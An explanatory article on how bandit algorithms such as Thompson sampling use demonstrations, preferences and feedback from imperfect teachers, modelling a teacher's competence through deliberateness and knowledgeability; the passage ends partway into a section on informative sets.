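# Learning from an imperfect teacher: how bandit algorithms estimate and discount a teacher's competence

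## Bandit problems, regret and the help a teacher can give

In a bandit problem, a learner, here an algorithm, repeatedly picks one of several options and receives a reward that depends partly on the option and partly on chance. The learner does not know beforehand which option is best, and it never sees what reward the other options would have given. The name comes from the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit", which is why the options are called arms. Seldin (2026), in *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, gives medical treatment as a classical example, because a given patient can receive only one treatment and the doctor sees only the outcome of that treatment. Choosing which advertisement to show to a visitor has the same form.

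A learner that starts from nothing has to try bad arms to find out that they are bad, and with many arms this takes many rounds. Hao, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Demonstrations to Improve Online Learning*, point out that almost all research on bandits assumes such a start, although useful records often exist. A teacher, such as a human expert, an older system or a language model, may have left those records or may be available to give advice. Good advice spares the learner much of the trial and error, but bad advice steers it towards poor arms, and it then needs further rounds to correct the mistake. *Calibration-Gated LLM Pseudo-Observations for Online Contextual Bandits* (2026) reports both effects on a single news-recommendation task with five arms, where a language model supplied predicted rewards to a bandit algorithm. A prompt written for the task cut the algorithm's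 losses by 19%, while a generic prompt made it perform worse than it did without a language model.

### Arms, rewards and regret

In the basic multi-armed bandit, each of $K$ arms has a fixed mean reward that the learner does not know, and a reward from one arm gives no information about the others. In the linear bandit, each arm is a known vector $a$ of $d$ numbers, and its mean reward is the inner product $\langle a, \theta\rangle$ with an unknown vector $\theta$ that all the arms share. Every reward is then evidence about $\theta$, and so about arms the learner has never tried. With a thousand films described by ten features each, for example, the learner has to estimate ten numbers instead of a thousand.

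Regret measures how well the learner does. It is the reward lost, summed over rounds, by not always choosing the best arm. If $\Delta(a)$ is the gap between the mean reward of the best arm and that of arm $a$, and $N_T(a)$ is the number of times the learner chooses $a$ in $T$ rounds, the expected regret is

$$\sum_a \Delta(a)\,\mathbb{E}[N_T(a)].$$

A learner whose regret grows in proportion to $T$ keeps making mistakes at the same rate. If regret grows more slowly, like $\sqrt{T}$ or $\ln T$, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

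Bayesian methods begin with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible worlds (in the linear bandit, over the possible values of $\theta$). Bayes' rule updates the prior to a posterior as data arrive. Bayesian regret is regret averaged over both the worlds drawn from the prior and the randomness of the rewards. A method with low Bayesian regret can therefore have high regret in a world with low prior probability.

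A small example illustrates most of what follows. There are two arms, A and B, whose mean rewards are (1, 0) in one possible world and (0, 1) in the other. The two worlds are equally likely beforehand, and each reward is the arm's mean plus Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance 1. Each wrong choice reduces the expected reward by 1, so a learner that always guessed at random would have an expected regret of $T/2$ after $T$ rounds. The standard deviation of the noise equals the difference between the two means, so a single reward is only weak evidence of which arm is better.

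### One round of Thompson sampling

A greedy learner always chooses the arm that looks best so far, which can fail badly. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) describes a learner with three arms that each give a reward of 1 or 0. It has tried the first two arms a thousand times each, with 600 and 400 successes, and the third arm five times, with two successes. A greedy learner would choose the first arm, and because further tries would hardly change that arm's estimate, it would probably never return to the third. Yet five tries are far too few to rule the third arm out. Making a fixed share of choices at random does not fix this well, because those choices try the second arm as often as the third, even though the second is almost certainly not the best.

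Thompson sampling, proposed in 1933 for clinical trials, draws one possible world from the current posterior and chooses the best arm in that world. A first round in the two-world example could run as follows.

1. The posterior, which is still the prior, gives each world a probability of 1/2.
2. The learner draws a world at random with those probabilities. Suppose it draws (1, 0).
3. Arm A is the best arm in that world, so the learner chooses A.
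4. A reward arrives, say 1.2.
5. Bayes' rule compares how likely a reward of 1.2 is under a mean of 1 and under a mean of 0. The ratio is $e^{1.2 - 0.5} \approx 2$, so the probability that A is the best arm rises from 1/2 to about 2/3.

In the next round the learner draws the world (1, 0) with probability 2/3. Any reward below 0.5 would have moved the posterior the other way.

The learner therefore chooses each arm with exactly the probability that the arm is best, given the data so far. In Russo and colleagues' three-arm example, those probabilities are about 0.82, 0 and 0.18, so the learner regularly tries the third arm, which has rarely been tried before, and almost never tries the second.

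The other main family of methods is upper-confidence-bound (UCB) algorithms, which compute an optimistic estimate for each arm and choose the arm with the highest one. The estimate is the arm's average reward so far plus a margin that shrinks as the arm is tried more often. Seldin proves that regret for UCB1, a standard version, grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, at a worse rate when the gaps between arms are small.

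### What uncertainty about the best arm costs

*An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2014) uses two ideas from information theory to show how much prior knowledge could reduce the regret of this kind of learner. Most later work builds on its answer.

Entropy measures how uncertain a quantity is. If $p_a$ is the probability that arm $a$ is the best arm, $A^*$, the entropy of the best arm is $H(A^*) = -\sum_a p_a \ln p_a$. It is zero when the learner knows the best arm and reaches its maximum, $\ln K$, when all $K$ arms are equally likely to be best. In the two-world example it starts at $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, which is one bit. With the probabilities 0.82, 0 and 0.18 it is about 0.47, less than half the maximum for three arms. Mutual information is the average amount by which observing one quantity reduces the entropy of another. In the two-world example,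 the mutual information between the first reward and the best arm is about 0.11, so observing that reward removes roughly a sixth of the initial uncertainty on average.

Russo and Van Roy connect the two ideas to regret through the information ratio. For a given round this is the square of the expected regret divided by the information that the round yields about the best arm. *Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning and Satisficing Thompson Sampling* (2017) glosses it as roughly the cost per bit of that information. If the ratio never exceeds some number $\bar\Gamma$, the Bayesian regret of Thompson sampling satisfies

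$$\text{Bayesian regret} \le \sqrt{\bar\Gamma \; H(A^*)\; T}.$$

The proof starts from the definition of the ratio, which makes the expected regret in a round equal to the square root of the product of the ratio and the information gained. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of these square roots over $T$ rounds is at most $\sqrt{TS}$, where $S$ is the sum of the products. The total information gained cannot exceed $H(A^*)$, the uncertainty at the start.

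The size of $\bar\Gamma$ depends on how much pulling one arm reveals about the others. For rewards between 0 and 1, it is at most $K/2$ in general and at most $d/2$ in a linear bandit. With a thousand unrelated arms, all equally likely to be best, and 100,000 rounds, the regret bound is about 18,600. If ten features describe the thousand arms, the bound is about 1,860.

Gaussian noise is unbounded, so the two-world example needs Russo and Van Roy's version of the result for unbounded rewards. In that version, the ratio stays below 2.5, and the bound after 100 rounds is about 13. Thompson sampling does much better than this bound. Its expected loss is 1/2 in the first round and then falls so fast that the total is about 3, no matter how many rounds follow. The example is easy because a reward from either arm is equally informative about which world is the real one, so the learner never has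 to give up reward to learn.

### Why a teacher's data has value

The entropy in the bound is the entropy at the moment the learner starts. If a teacher's data arrive before that moment, the learner can treat the posterior given those data as its new prior. Jarne Ornia, Dyer and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Decision Making observing an Expert*, write the result out for a dataset $D$:

$$\text{Bayesian regret} \le C\sqrt{T\,\big(H(A^*) - I(A^*; D)\big)},$$

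where $I(A^*; D)$ is the mutual information between the best arm and the data, and $C$ depends on the problem. In this bound the teacher's data are worth exactly as much as they reduce uncertainty about which arm is best. Precise knowledge of how bad the two worst arms are is worth nothing, though it is true knowledge of the world. A teacher who is reliably wrong, on the other hand, can be very useful. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (2021) makes this point about trainers who label a game-playing program's moves right or wrong: the paper notes that a trainer who is always wrong helps as much as one who is always right, once the learner knows it.

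The theorem assumes that the learner interprets the data correctly, which requires a correct model of how the teacher produced them, including how often the teacher makes mistakes and how far its beliefs are from the truth. If the model is wrong, the teacher's data can make the learner more confident while moving it further from the best arm. Even with the right model, the guarantee holds only on average, since an unlucky dataset can leave the learner less certain than before.

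The bound also understates how much a good teacher can help. Hao and colleagues observe that entropy is never more than $\ln K$, so lowering it improves the bound only logarithmically, and that the usual upper limit on the information ratio does not depend on the prior. Suppose a teacher's records leave ten of the thousand unrelated arms about equally likely to be best and make the rest very improbable, though not impossible. The bound falls from 18,600 to roughly 10,700, whereas a learner choosing among only those ten arms would have a bound of about 1,070. The entropy term therefore misses most of the benefit of having fewer plausible arms. Hao and colleagues recover it with an analysis that counts the arms that remain plausible given the teacher's data.

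### Kinds of help

A demonstration records an arm that the teacher chose, sometimes with the resulting reward. Hao and colleagues use demonstrations that include the reward, which give the learner two kinds of evidence. The reward is evidence of the arm's value, just as it would be if the learner had chosen the arm itself. The choice is also evidence, because a competent teacher tends to choose good arms. Without rewards, the learner has only the teacher's choices, and how useful they are depends entirely on the teacher's competence.

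A preference is a judgment about which of two arms is better. Seldin remarks that people are much better at comparing items than at giving one an absolute value. Agnihotri, Ramachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Online Bandit Learning with Offline Preference Data for Improved RLHF*, add that preferences are less noisy than scores and easier to combine across raters, but generally carry less information. Their work is motivated by the training of language and image models, where the arms are a model's outputs and human raters have already compared many pairs.

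A teacher can also watch the learner act and call each action right or wrong. The method Advise, which Griffith and colleagues published in 2013, assumes that the trainer is correct with a fixed probability $C$. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) gives its rule: if an action has received $\Delta$ more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, the probability that it is a good action is

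$$\frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta} + (1-C)^{\Delta}}.$$

With $C = 0.8$ and two more "right" labels than "wrong", this comes to 0.94. With $C = 0.5$ it stays at 0.5 whatever the trainer says. With $C = 0.2$ and two more "wrong" labels than "right", it is 0.94 again, because a trainer who is usually wrong still gives useful information. The rule treats a verdict as evidence about what to do, and *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as the central theoretical advance of research on human feedback. TAMER, an older method, predicts the trainer's verdicts and maximises them instead of the task's own reward.

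A teacher's help looks least informative when the learner sees the rewards the teacher received but not which arms the teacher chose. Jarne Ornia and colleagues show that the learner can still use these rewards to identify the best arm, by ruling out worlds in which the best arm would give different rewards. They tested this with 500 candidate worlds of 50 arms each. When the reward distributions differed from world to world, seeing 2,000 of the teacher's rewards brought the learner's regret almost to zero from the start. When the worlds contained the same distributions in a different order, the best arm had the same distribution in every world, so seeing the teacher's rewards brought no improvement.

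### Help before learning and help during it

Help given before the first round acts through the prior. *LLM-Derived Priors for Thompson Sampling in Cold-Start Comment Recommendation* (2026) describes a live recommendation system that uses a language model's reading of each new comment to set its prior, because new comments have little or no reader feedback. The gain from a better prior tends to come early. In *ParetoBandit* (2026), a system that routes requests among language models, priors built from past data lowered average regret at every budget level, mostly in the first phase of learning. They also prevented the occasional very bad run that a cold start produced. These gains depend on the prior being roughly right.

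Help during learning can respond to what the learner has found so far, and the learner can check it against its own rewards. In the news-recommendation experiments with a language model, the weight on the model's predictions shrinks as real rewards accumulate. Agnihotri and colleagues combine the two forms of help, using preferences collected before learning and numerical rewards once it has begun. In the older setting of bandits with expert advice, several advisers make a recommendation in every round. Jarne Ornia and colleagues study a learner that can process only one observation per round, either the teacher's outcome or its own, so whenever it uses the teacher's it misses the information in its own reward.

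## What competence means: random slips and mistaken beliefs

A teacher can recommend a poor arm because it knows which arm is best but carelessly picks another, or because it chooses carefully but is wrong about the rewards. A learner cannot tell the reason from a single recommendation, yet the value of later recommendations depends on the reason. Hao and colleagues therefore describe competence with two numbers. Deliberateness (β) measures how carefully the teacher chooses, and knowledgeability (λ) measures how much it knows. Agnihotri and colleagues keep both numbers for raters who compare pairs of arms, as does *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025).

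### The definition

The true rewards depend on a vector $\theta$, as in any linear bandit. The teacher does not know $\theta$. It has a belief, another vector $\vartheta$, which the model draws from a Gaussian distribution around the truth:

$$\vartheta \sim \mathcal{N}(\theta,\; I/\lambda^2).$$

Each component of the belief misses the truth by a random amount with standard deviation $1/\lambda$, independently of the others. The teacher then picks arm $a$ with probability

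$$P(a \mid \vartheta) = \frac{e^{\beta \langle a, \vartheta\rangle}}{\sum_b e^{\beta \langle b, \vartheta\rangle}}.$$

This is the softmax rule, long used to model human choice under the name Boltzmann rationality. The teacher is more likely to pick an arm when it expects more reward from it, and β sets how sharply the probability rises with expected reward. The model draws the teacher's belief once and keeps it for every demonstration, but draws a new choice of arm from the softmax each time.

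At β = 0 all arms are equally likely, so the teacher's choices carry no information, however much it knows. As β goes to infinity, the teacher always picks the arm it believes best. As λ goes to infinity, the teacher's beliefs become exact and only carelessness can lead to a bad choice. At λ = 0 the variance is infinite and the teacher's beliefs are unrelated to the truth.

Choices from a teacher with β = 0 and from one with λ = 0 are equally worthless, but they look different. The teacher with β = 0 spreads its choices evenly over the arms, while the one with λ = 0 and any positive β has beliefs so extreme that it picks the same arm practically every time. Anyone who judged by consistency would take the second teacher for an expert. Similarly, *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) found that spammers among paid annotators were often less random than everyone else on labelling tasks where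 honest people can disagree.

The value of β means little without the scale of the rewards and the number of arms. With two arms whose mean rewards differ by 1, a fully informed teacher with β = 2 picks the better one 88% of the time, but only 55% of the time if they differ by 0.1. With 1,000 arms, one of which is better than each of the others by 1, the same teacher picks the best arm less than 1% of the time. A β that fits a teacher on one problem may therefore be badly wrong on another.

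### Repetition cures slips

In the earlier example with two arms, A and B, the mean rewards are (1, 0) in one world and (0, 1) in the other. A fully informed teacher picks A with probability $e^\beta/(e^\beta+1)$ in the first world and $1/(e^\beta+1)$ in the second. Each demonstration of A therefore multiplies the odds that A is the best arm by $e^\beta$, and each demonstration of B divides them by the same factor.

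Because slips are independent, these factors multiply. Three demonstrations of A give odds of $e^{6}$, about 403 to 1, if the teacher is careful (β = 2), and $e^{1.5}$, about 4.5 to 1, if the teacher is careless (β = 0.5). Each demonstration from the careless teacher is less informative, but twelve demonstrations of A from it give the same odds as three from the careful one. With any β above zero, enough demonstrations will establish which option is better.

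### Repetition does not cure a mistaken belief

Now suppose the teacher never slips (β is infinite) but λ = 1. In the world (1, 0), the true difference between the arms is 1. The teacher's belief about each arm has an error with variance 1, so the difference it perceives is Gaussian with mean 1 and variance 2. It picks A if that difference is positive, which happens with probability $\Phi(1/\sqrt{2}) \approx 0.76$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

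The first demonstration of A gives odds of 0.76 to 0.24, or about 3.2 to 1, that A is best. The second doesn't change the odds, because a teacher who has picked A once will pick it again whether or not A is best. The table shows the odds that A is best after the teacher has chosen A every time.

| Teacher | 1 demonstration | 3 demonstrations | 10 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2, λ infinite | 7.4 | 403 | 485 million |
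| β = 0.5, λ infinite | 1.6 | 4.5 | 148 |
| β infinite, λ = 1 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

No single number could rank these teachers. One demonstration from the careful but misinformed teacher is more informative than one from the careless teacher, but by the third demonstration the order has reversed. Confusing the two kinds of teacher can also make a learner overconfident. If it treated the misinformed teacher's ten choices as ten independent judgments, each right with probability 0.76, it would put the odds that the teacher is right at about 100,000 to 1, when the chance that the teacher is wrong is still 24%.

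When β and λ are both finite, how often the teacher strays from its favourite arm shows how strongly it prefers that arm. Take β = 2 and λ = 1, and suppose the learner has a very long record. If the teacher picked A 98% of the time, it must believe A is better by about 2, and the odds that A is best are about 7.4 to 1. If it picked A only 60% of the time, it believes the gap is about 0.2, and the odds are 1.2 to 1. A teacher who slips now and then can therefore convey more than one who never does, since the latter reveals only which arm it prefers. But the ceiling on accuracy does not change. A learner that relies on the demonstrations alone will still settle on the wrong arm 24% of the time, averaged over teachers of this kind.

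To get past that ceiling, the learner needs evidence that does not come from the same belief, such as its own rewards or another teacher. Hao and colleagues extend the model to several experts, each with its own β, λ and belief. If two teachers with infinite β and λ = 1 both pick A, the odds are about 10 to 1, provided their errors are independent, which they would not be if both teachers had read the same misleading report.

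People's errors probably do persist in this way. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, give the example of a commuter who can take route A, B or C to work. B is the shortest, but for four days the commuter takes A. If the rewards are known, ordinary Boltzmann rationality still predicts B on the fifth day, because it treats each day's error as independent. Laidlaw and Dragan instead put a probability distribution over whole policies (complete rules for what to do in each situation) and update it as they observe the commuter's choices, so their model predicts A.

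They tested it on Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. It predicted real players' behaviour far more accurately than Boltzmann rationality did, and about as well as a model trained on much more human data. In a bandit, the fixed belief $\vartheta$ similarly correlates the teacher's choices, so one mistake makes the same mistake more likely next time.

### Simpler and richer definitions

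In *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022) assume that the demonstrator follows the optimal policy with probability ρ and otherwise acts uniformly at random, so all its errors are slips. Hao and colleagues call the bandit version an ε-greedy expert and object that it unrealistically assumes perfect knowledge of the rewards.

An ε-greedy teacher is also equally likely to pick any of the wrong arms. Take three arms with mean rewards 1, 0.9 and 0. A fully informed softmax teacher with β = 5 picks them with probabilities of about 0.62, 0.38 and 0.004, so nearly all its errors are choices of the second-best arm. An ε-greedy teacher that also picks the best arm with probability 0.62 picks each of the other two with probability 0.19. This difference matters to a learner trying to judge the second-best arm. With only two arms, any fully informed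 softmax teacher has an exact ε-greedy equivalent.

One advantage of Beliaev and colleagues' method is that ρ can vary with the situation. They describe each situation by the skills it requires and each demonstrator by the skills they have, and compute ρ from the match between the two. One demonstrator can then be good at washing dishes and another at vacuuming. The method beat competing methods in 21 of 23 settings, which included robot control and chess endgames. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, makes the corresponding change to the softmax rule by replacing the constant β with a function of the state.

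A teacher's own score is a poor measure of its competence when learners will need advice in states the teacher has rarely visited. In *Improving interactive reinforcement learning*, Cruz, Magg and colleagues (2019) trained simulated robots to clean a table, which a robot could do by a shorter or a longer sequence of steps, and then used some of the robots to teach others. The robot with the highest score had specialised in the shorter sequence and had never visited some of the states on the longer one. A robot that had practised both sequences equally scored much lower, but its pupils earned more reward and learned faster than the specialist's pupils.

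For verdicts, the Advise method in *Policy Shaping*, by Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, reduces competence to C, the probability that a label is correct. In the two-world example, a fully informed teacher with deliberateness β has $C = e^\beta/(1+e^\beta)$, so β = 2 gives C = 0.88. Griffith and colleagues assume that the human knows the right answer and that noise enters on the way to the learner. They conclude from this that, given enough time, any C other than 0.5 provides enough information to identify the best action with certainty. The conclusion fails for a teacher with a fixed false belief, because further labels repeat the same error.

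Even a number this crude is useful. When simulated labels were correct only 55% of the time, a Pac-Man player using Advise did about as well as one without a teacher. Three methods with no explicit estimate of the teacher's reliability did worse than the player without a teacher.

The most permissive definition allows the teacher any distribution over answers for each possible truth. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), a survey, describes these distributions as the annotator's confusion matrix. The matrix can represent a teacher who regularly mistakes one particular arm for another, or a spammer, whose answers have the same distribution whatever the truth. It has $K(K-1)$ unknown numbers for $K$ arms, which is 20 for five arms and 999,000 for a thousand. Annotators label many items with different true answers, so their records can fill in the matrix, but a single bandit problem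 has one best arm, so a teacher's demonstrations there give information about only one column. If the rest of the matrix is unconstrained, any record of choices is compatible with any arm being the best.

The model with β and λ is less restrictive than it looks. Hao and colleagues remark that in the basic multi-armed bandit, a softmax teacher with a suitable belief can reproduce any fixed distribution over the arms. The Gaussian around the true rewards restricts the model by making beliefs close to those rewards more probable than beliefs far from them. Without some such link between the true rewards and the teacher's beliefs, a learner could infer only the teacher's habits from its choices.

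### A teacher who is reliably wrong

Under the rule in Advise, a teacher whom the learner knows to be usually wrong is as useful as one who is right equally often. Such a teacher has a C below one half, but no value of β or λ can describe one because neither parameter can be negative. In the two-world example, a demonstration of A therefore never counts against A.

The symmetry depends on there being two possible answers. With ten arms, one demonstration from a teacher who is always right identifies the best arm, while one from a teacher who is always wrong leaves nine candidates. The learner also has to discover that the teacher is wrong, which it cannot do from the teacher's labels alone. Griffith and colleagues tested no value of C below 0.55.

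People can make the discovery from their own rewards. Schultner, Molleman and Lindström (2025), in *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies*, had participants choose repeatedly between two options while seeing what others had chosen. For one group the majority favoured the better option, and for the other group the worse one. On the first trial with two new options, 92% of those who had seen a reliable majority followed the majority, against 30% of those who had seen a misleading one. Most of the second group had evidently learned to do the opposite of what the majority did, though they did this less uniformly than the first group followed the majority.

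### A teacher with different goals

A teacher may know the rewards perfectly, never slip, and still give poor advice because it has a different goal. Suppose a salesperson in the two-world example earns a commission worth 1.5 whenever the customer takes B. In the world (1, 0), the salesperson compares 1 for A with 1.5 for B and recommends B. In the world (0, 1), the salesperson compares 0 with 2.5 and again recommends B, so the recommendation carries no information about which world is real. With a commission of 0.5, the salesperson would recommend the better arm in both worlds, and the difference in goals would do no harm.

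Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that λ can cover some cases of this sort. When a system learns from a population's preferences and then adapts to one user, they interpret λ as how closely that user is expected to align with the population. The arithmetic is the same whether $\vartheta$ differs from $\theta$ through ignorance or taste. But the Gaussian treats differences in every direction as equally likely, while a commission pushes in only one. A learner that assumed λ = 1 and infinite β would take the salesperson's recommendation as evidence of 3.2 to 1 for B, and would repeat this mistake with every such salesperson.

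An observer often cannot tell from a few choices whether the teacher lacks knowledge, lacks self-control or has different tastes. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) considers someone who ends up at a donut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. A model that treats all deviations as random noise infers that the person prefers donuts. The paper's model, which allows for temptation, assigns a probability of 0.59 to the person preferring the café. In another example, a detour makes sense if the person wanted noodles and did not know that the noodle shop was closed.

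The same difficulty arises when experts know something the learner does not see. A doctor may correctly choose different treatments for patients whose records look identical, and those choices will look like slips. *Sequential Decision Making with Expert Demonstrations under Unobserved Heterogeneity* (2024) simulated bandits of this kind and found that expert data helped more when the hidden differences had less effect on which arm was best.

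When a learner has many teachers, it can discount a minority's views by treating different goals as incompetence. *Balancing Quality and Variation* found that filters meant to catch spammers by their labelling behaviour often removed annotators with minority opinions instead. The filters worked best when they removed only a small share of the annotators.

### A teacher who responds to the learner

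All these definitions assume that the teacher's judgment of an arm does not depend on the learner's past behavior. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) showed that this is false for human trainers. Online participants trained a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without stepping on certain cells. In the first two rounds, the dog crossed the forbidden cells, took an unnecessary detour, or walked the best route. In the third round, every dog took the detour. On a scale from −50 to 50, feedback on the first step of that detour averaged +9.8 when the dog had previously crossed the forbidden cells, −18.3 when it had taken the detour, and −10.8 when it had walked the best route.

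MacGlashan and colleagues model such feedback with the advantage function, which measures how much better an action is than the learner's current behaviour. In a bandit, this is the arm's mean reward minus the average reward that the learner's present mix of choices earns. Take three arms with means of 1, 0.6 and 0. A learner that nearly always chooses the worst arm gets feedback of about +0.6 when it tries the middle one. Once it nearly always chooses the best arm, the same try gets −0.4. If it collects ten "right" labels early on and ten "wrong" labels later, the rule in Advise cancels them out and puts the chance that the arm is good at one half, as though the teacher had been guessing. Yet this teacher has made no error. (With only two arms the sign never changes, so the problem needs at least three.)

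Their algorithm, COACH, uses the feedback directly as an estimate of the advantage. They used it to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours, each in under two minutes. TAMER, which assumes that feedback does not depend on the learner's behaviour, learned only the three simpler ones. The trainer was one of the researchers and deliberately used the teaching strategies that COACH supports, so the comparison is weak evidence of how the two methods would perform with an ordinary user. According to *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, tests with simulated feedback showed that the convergence of such algorithms depends critically on whether they receive the kind of feedback they assume. The kind of feedback a trainer gives can vary with the task, the trainer and the instructions the trainer receives.

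## Using demonstrations: informed Thompson sampling

With a model that predicts a teacher's choices from the true rewards, a learner can use Bayes' rule to infer from those choices how probable each possible set of rewards is. Hao and colleagues built informed Thompson sampling on this idea. The learner turns the demonstrations into a prior, then runs ordinary Thompson sampling from it. Earlier algorithms that began with stored data ignored the quality of its source and, Hao and colleagues argue, gained little from the data.

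### Two kinds of evidence in a demonstration

Let $\bar A_n$ be the arm in the $n$th demonstration and $\bar R_n$ its reward. If $\nu_0$ is the learner's prior before any demonstrations, its informed prior after $N$ of them is

$$P(\theta \mid D_0)\;\propto\;\nu_0(\theta)\;\underbrace{P(\bar A_1,\dots,\bar A_N \mid \theta)}_{\text{choices}}\;\underbrace{\prod_{n=1}^{N} P(\bar R_n \mid \bar A_n,\theta)}_{\text{rewards}}.$$

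The two factors can point to different arms.

In the two-world example, suppose a fully informed teacher with β = 2 chooses arm A and receives a disappointing reward of 0.1. The reward multiplies the odds that A is best by $e^{0.1-0.5} \approx 0.67$, so a learner that used only the reward would put the probability of A at 40% and favour B. The teacher's choice multiplies the odds by $e^2 \approx 7.4$. Together they give odds of about 5 to 1 in favour of A, a probability of 83%.

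The choice factor also discounts a poor teacher. At β = 0 it is the same in every possible world, so it cancels, leaving only the reward evidence. At small λ the factor is nearly constant too. A teacher with λ = 0.1 who never slips picks A 53% of the time when A is best, so any number of its demonstrations of A gives odds of only 1.12 to 1 that A is best.

Hao and colleagues write the choice factor as a product with one term per demonstration. This product is exact only when λ is infinite, because a teacher with a mistaken belief repeats the same mistake across demonstrations. The practical version of their algorithm avoids this problem by estimating the teacher's belief along with the true rewards.

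### How the choices change exploration

Suppose one of five arms has a mean reward of 1 and the others have a mean reward of 0. The learner initially considers each arm equally likely to be the good one. A fully informed teacher with β = 1 chooses arm 1 twice, for an average reward of 1, and arm 2 once, for a reward of 0. The table gives the probability that Thompson sampling picks each arm in its first round when the learner has no demonstrations (uninformed), uses only their rewards (partially informed), or uses both the rewards and the teacher's choices (informed).

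| Learner | Arm 1 | Arm 2 | Each of arms 3, 4 and 5 | Arms 3, 4 and 5 together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformed | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Partially informed | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.47 |
| Informed | 0.81 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.12 |

Nearly half of the partially informed learner's first choices still go to the three arms that the teacher never chose. It chooses each of them more often than arm 2, for which it has one unfavorable observation. The informed learner treats the teacher's failure to choose an arm as evidence against that arm, so it tries those three arms only 12% of the time.

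The probabilities never reach zero while β is finite, so the learner's own rewards can outweigh the teacher's advice. The informed learner starts with odds of 20 to 1 for arm 1 over arm 4. If arm 4 is the best, each pull of arm 1 lowers the logarithm of those odds by 0.5 on average, so about six pulls bring them to even.

### A loss with three parts

With a Gaussian prior and Gaussian noise, the posterior stays Gaussian if the learner uses only reward evidence, and the learner can update it with a short formula. The denominator of the softmax rule makes the posterior non-Gaussian, so this formula no longer applies. Hao and colleagues therefore replace the exact posterior with an optimisation problem.

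The loss scores a pair of vectors: a candidate θ for the true rewards and a candidate ϑ for the teacher's belief. A lower score means a more probable pair. If $\Sigma_0$ is the covariance of a prior centred on zero and the noise has variance 1, the three parts are

$$\mathcal L_1 = -2\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big(\beta\langle \bar A_n,\vartheta\rangle-\ln\sum_b e^{\beta\langle b,\vartheta\rangle}\Big),$$

$$\mathcal L_2=\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(\bar R_n-\langle \bar A_n,\theta\rangle\big)^2+\sum_{\tau=1}^{t}\big(R_\tau-\langle A_\tau,\theta\rangle\big)^2,$$

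$$\mathcal L_3=\lambda^2\lVert\vartheta-\theta\rVert^2+\theta^\top\Sigma_0^{-1}\theta .$$

$\mathcal L_1$ is low when the belief ϑ explains the teacher's choices. It acts as an imitation loss, which rewards a learner for copying a teacher. $\mathcal L_2$ is low when θ explains both the teacher's rewards and the $t$ rewards the learner has collected itself. $\mathcal L_3$ keeps ϑ close to θ, and θ close to the original prior.

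The teacher's choices appear only in $\mathcal L_1$, which contains ϑ but not θ. They can therefore affect the learner's estimate of the rewards only through the term $\lambda^2\lVert\vartheta-\theta\rVert^2$, which penalizes differences between the two vectors. With λ = 10, a difference of 0.1 in one component adds the same penalty as mispredicting one reward by 1. With λ = 0.1, the difference can be 10 for the same penalty, so ϑ can fit the teacher's choices while θ hardly changes. As λ goes to infinity, the two vectors become equal, and the choices directly affect the estimate of θ.

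The number of choice terms stays at $N$ while the number of reward terms grows by one each round. The teacher's relative influence therefore shrinks as the learner gathers experience, without a schedule for reducing it.

### From the lowest loss to a posterior sample

The pair with the lowest loss is the most probable one, and a learner that always acted on it would be greedy. Thompson sampling requires a random draw that varies as much as the posterior does. Hao and colleagues get one by adding noise to the loss before minimising it, a technique called Bayesian bootstrapping. They multiply each choice term by a random weight from the exponential distribution with mean 1, add Gaussian noise with variance 1 to every recorded reward, and shift the centres of the two prior terms by random draws from the prior.

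A single arm shows why this works. Let its mean reward have a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and let $n$ observed rewards have sum $S$. The exact posterior is Gaussian with mean $S/(n+1)$ and variance $1/(n+1)$. The value that minimises the perturbed loss is

$$\hat\theta=\frac{S+\xi_1+\dots+\xi_n+\tilde\theta_0}{n+1},$$

where the ξ's are the noise on the rewards and $\tilde\theta_0$ is the draw from the prior. Its mean is also $S/(n+1)$. The numerator contains $n+1$ independent draws with variance 1, so its variance is $(n+1)/(n+1)^2 = 1/(n+1)$, as it should be.

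*Ensemble Sampling* (Lu and Van Roy, 2017) shows that the match is exact for any linear bandit with Gaussian noise if the sequence of arms is fixed in advance. Its method keeps a set of perturbed models for the whole run, so old perturbations influence later choices of arm and the match becomes approximate. Informed Thompson sampling draws new perturbations in every round, which keeps the reward part exact however the learner picked its arms but requires solving a larger problem each round. The random weights on the teacher's choices have no such guarantee, because the softmax likelihood is not Gaussian.

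The paper also gives the variance of the shift for the teacher's belief as 1/λ, but its own model implies 1/λ². At λ = 10 the printed value is ten times too large, and an implementation that used it would underestimate the teacher's knowledge.

Before the first round, the learner estimates β from the demonstrations and takes λ as given. Each round then has four steps.

1. The learner draws a new set of weights, reward noise and prior shifts.
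2. It minimises the perturbed loss over θ and ϑ. The loss is convex, so a standard solver finds the minimum.
3. It chooses the arm with the highest reward under the resulting θ and discards ϑ.
4. It receives a reward and adds it to $\mathcal L_2$.

### The informative set

Hao and colleagues improve on the entropy bound using the concept of an informative set. A set of arms $U$, determined by the demonstrations, is $(1-\varepsilon)$-informative if it contains the best arm with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. The set of all arms always qualifies, so the aim is to find a much smaller one. The learner doesn't need to know $U$, because only the analysis uses it.

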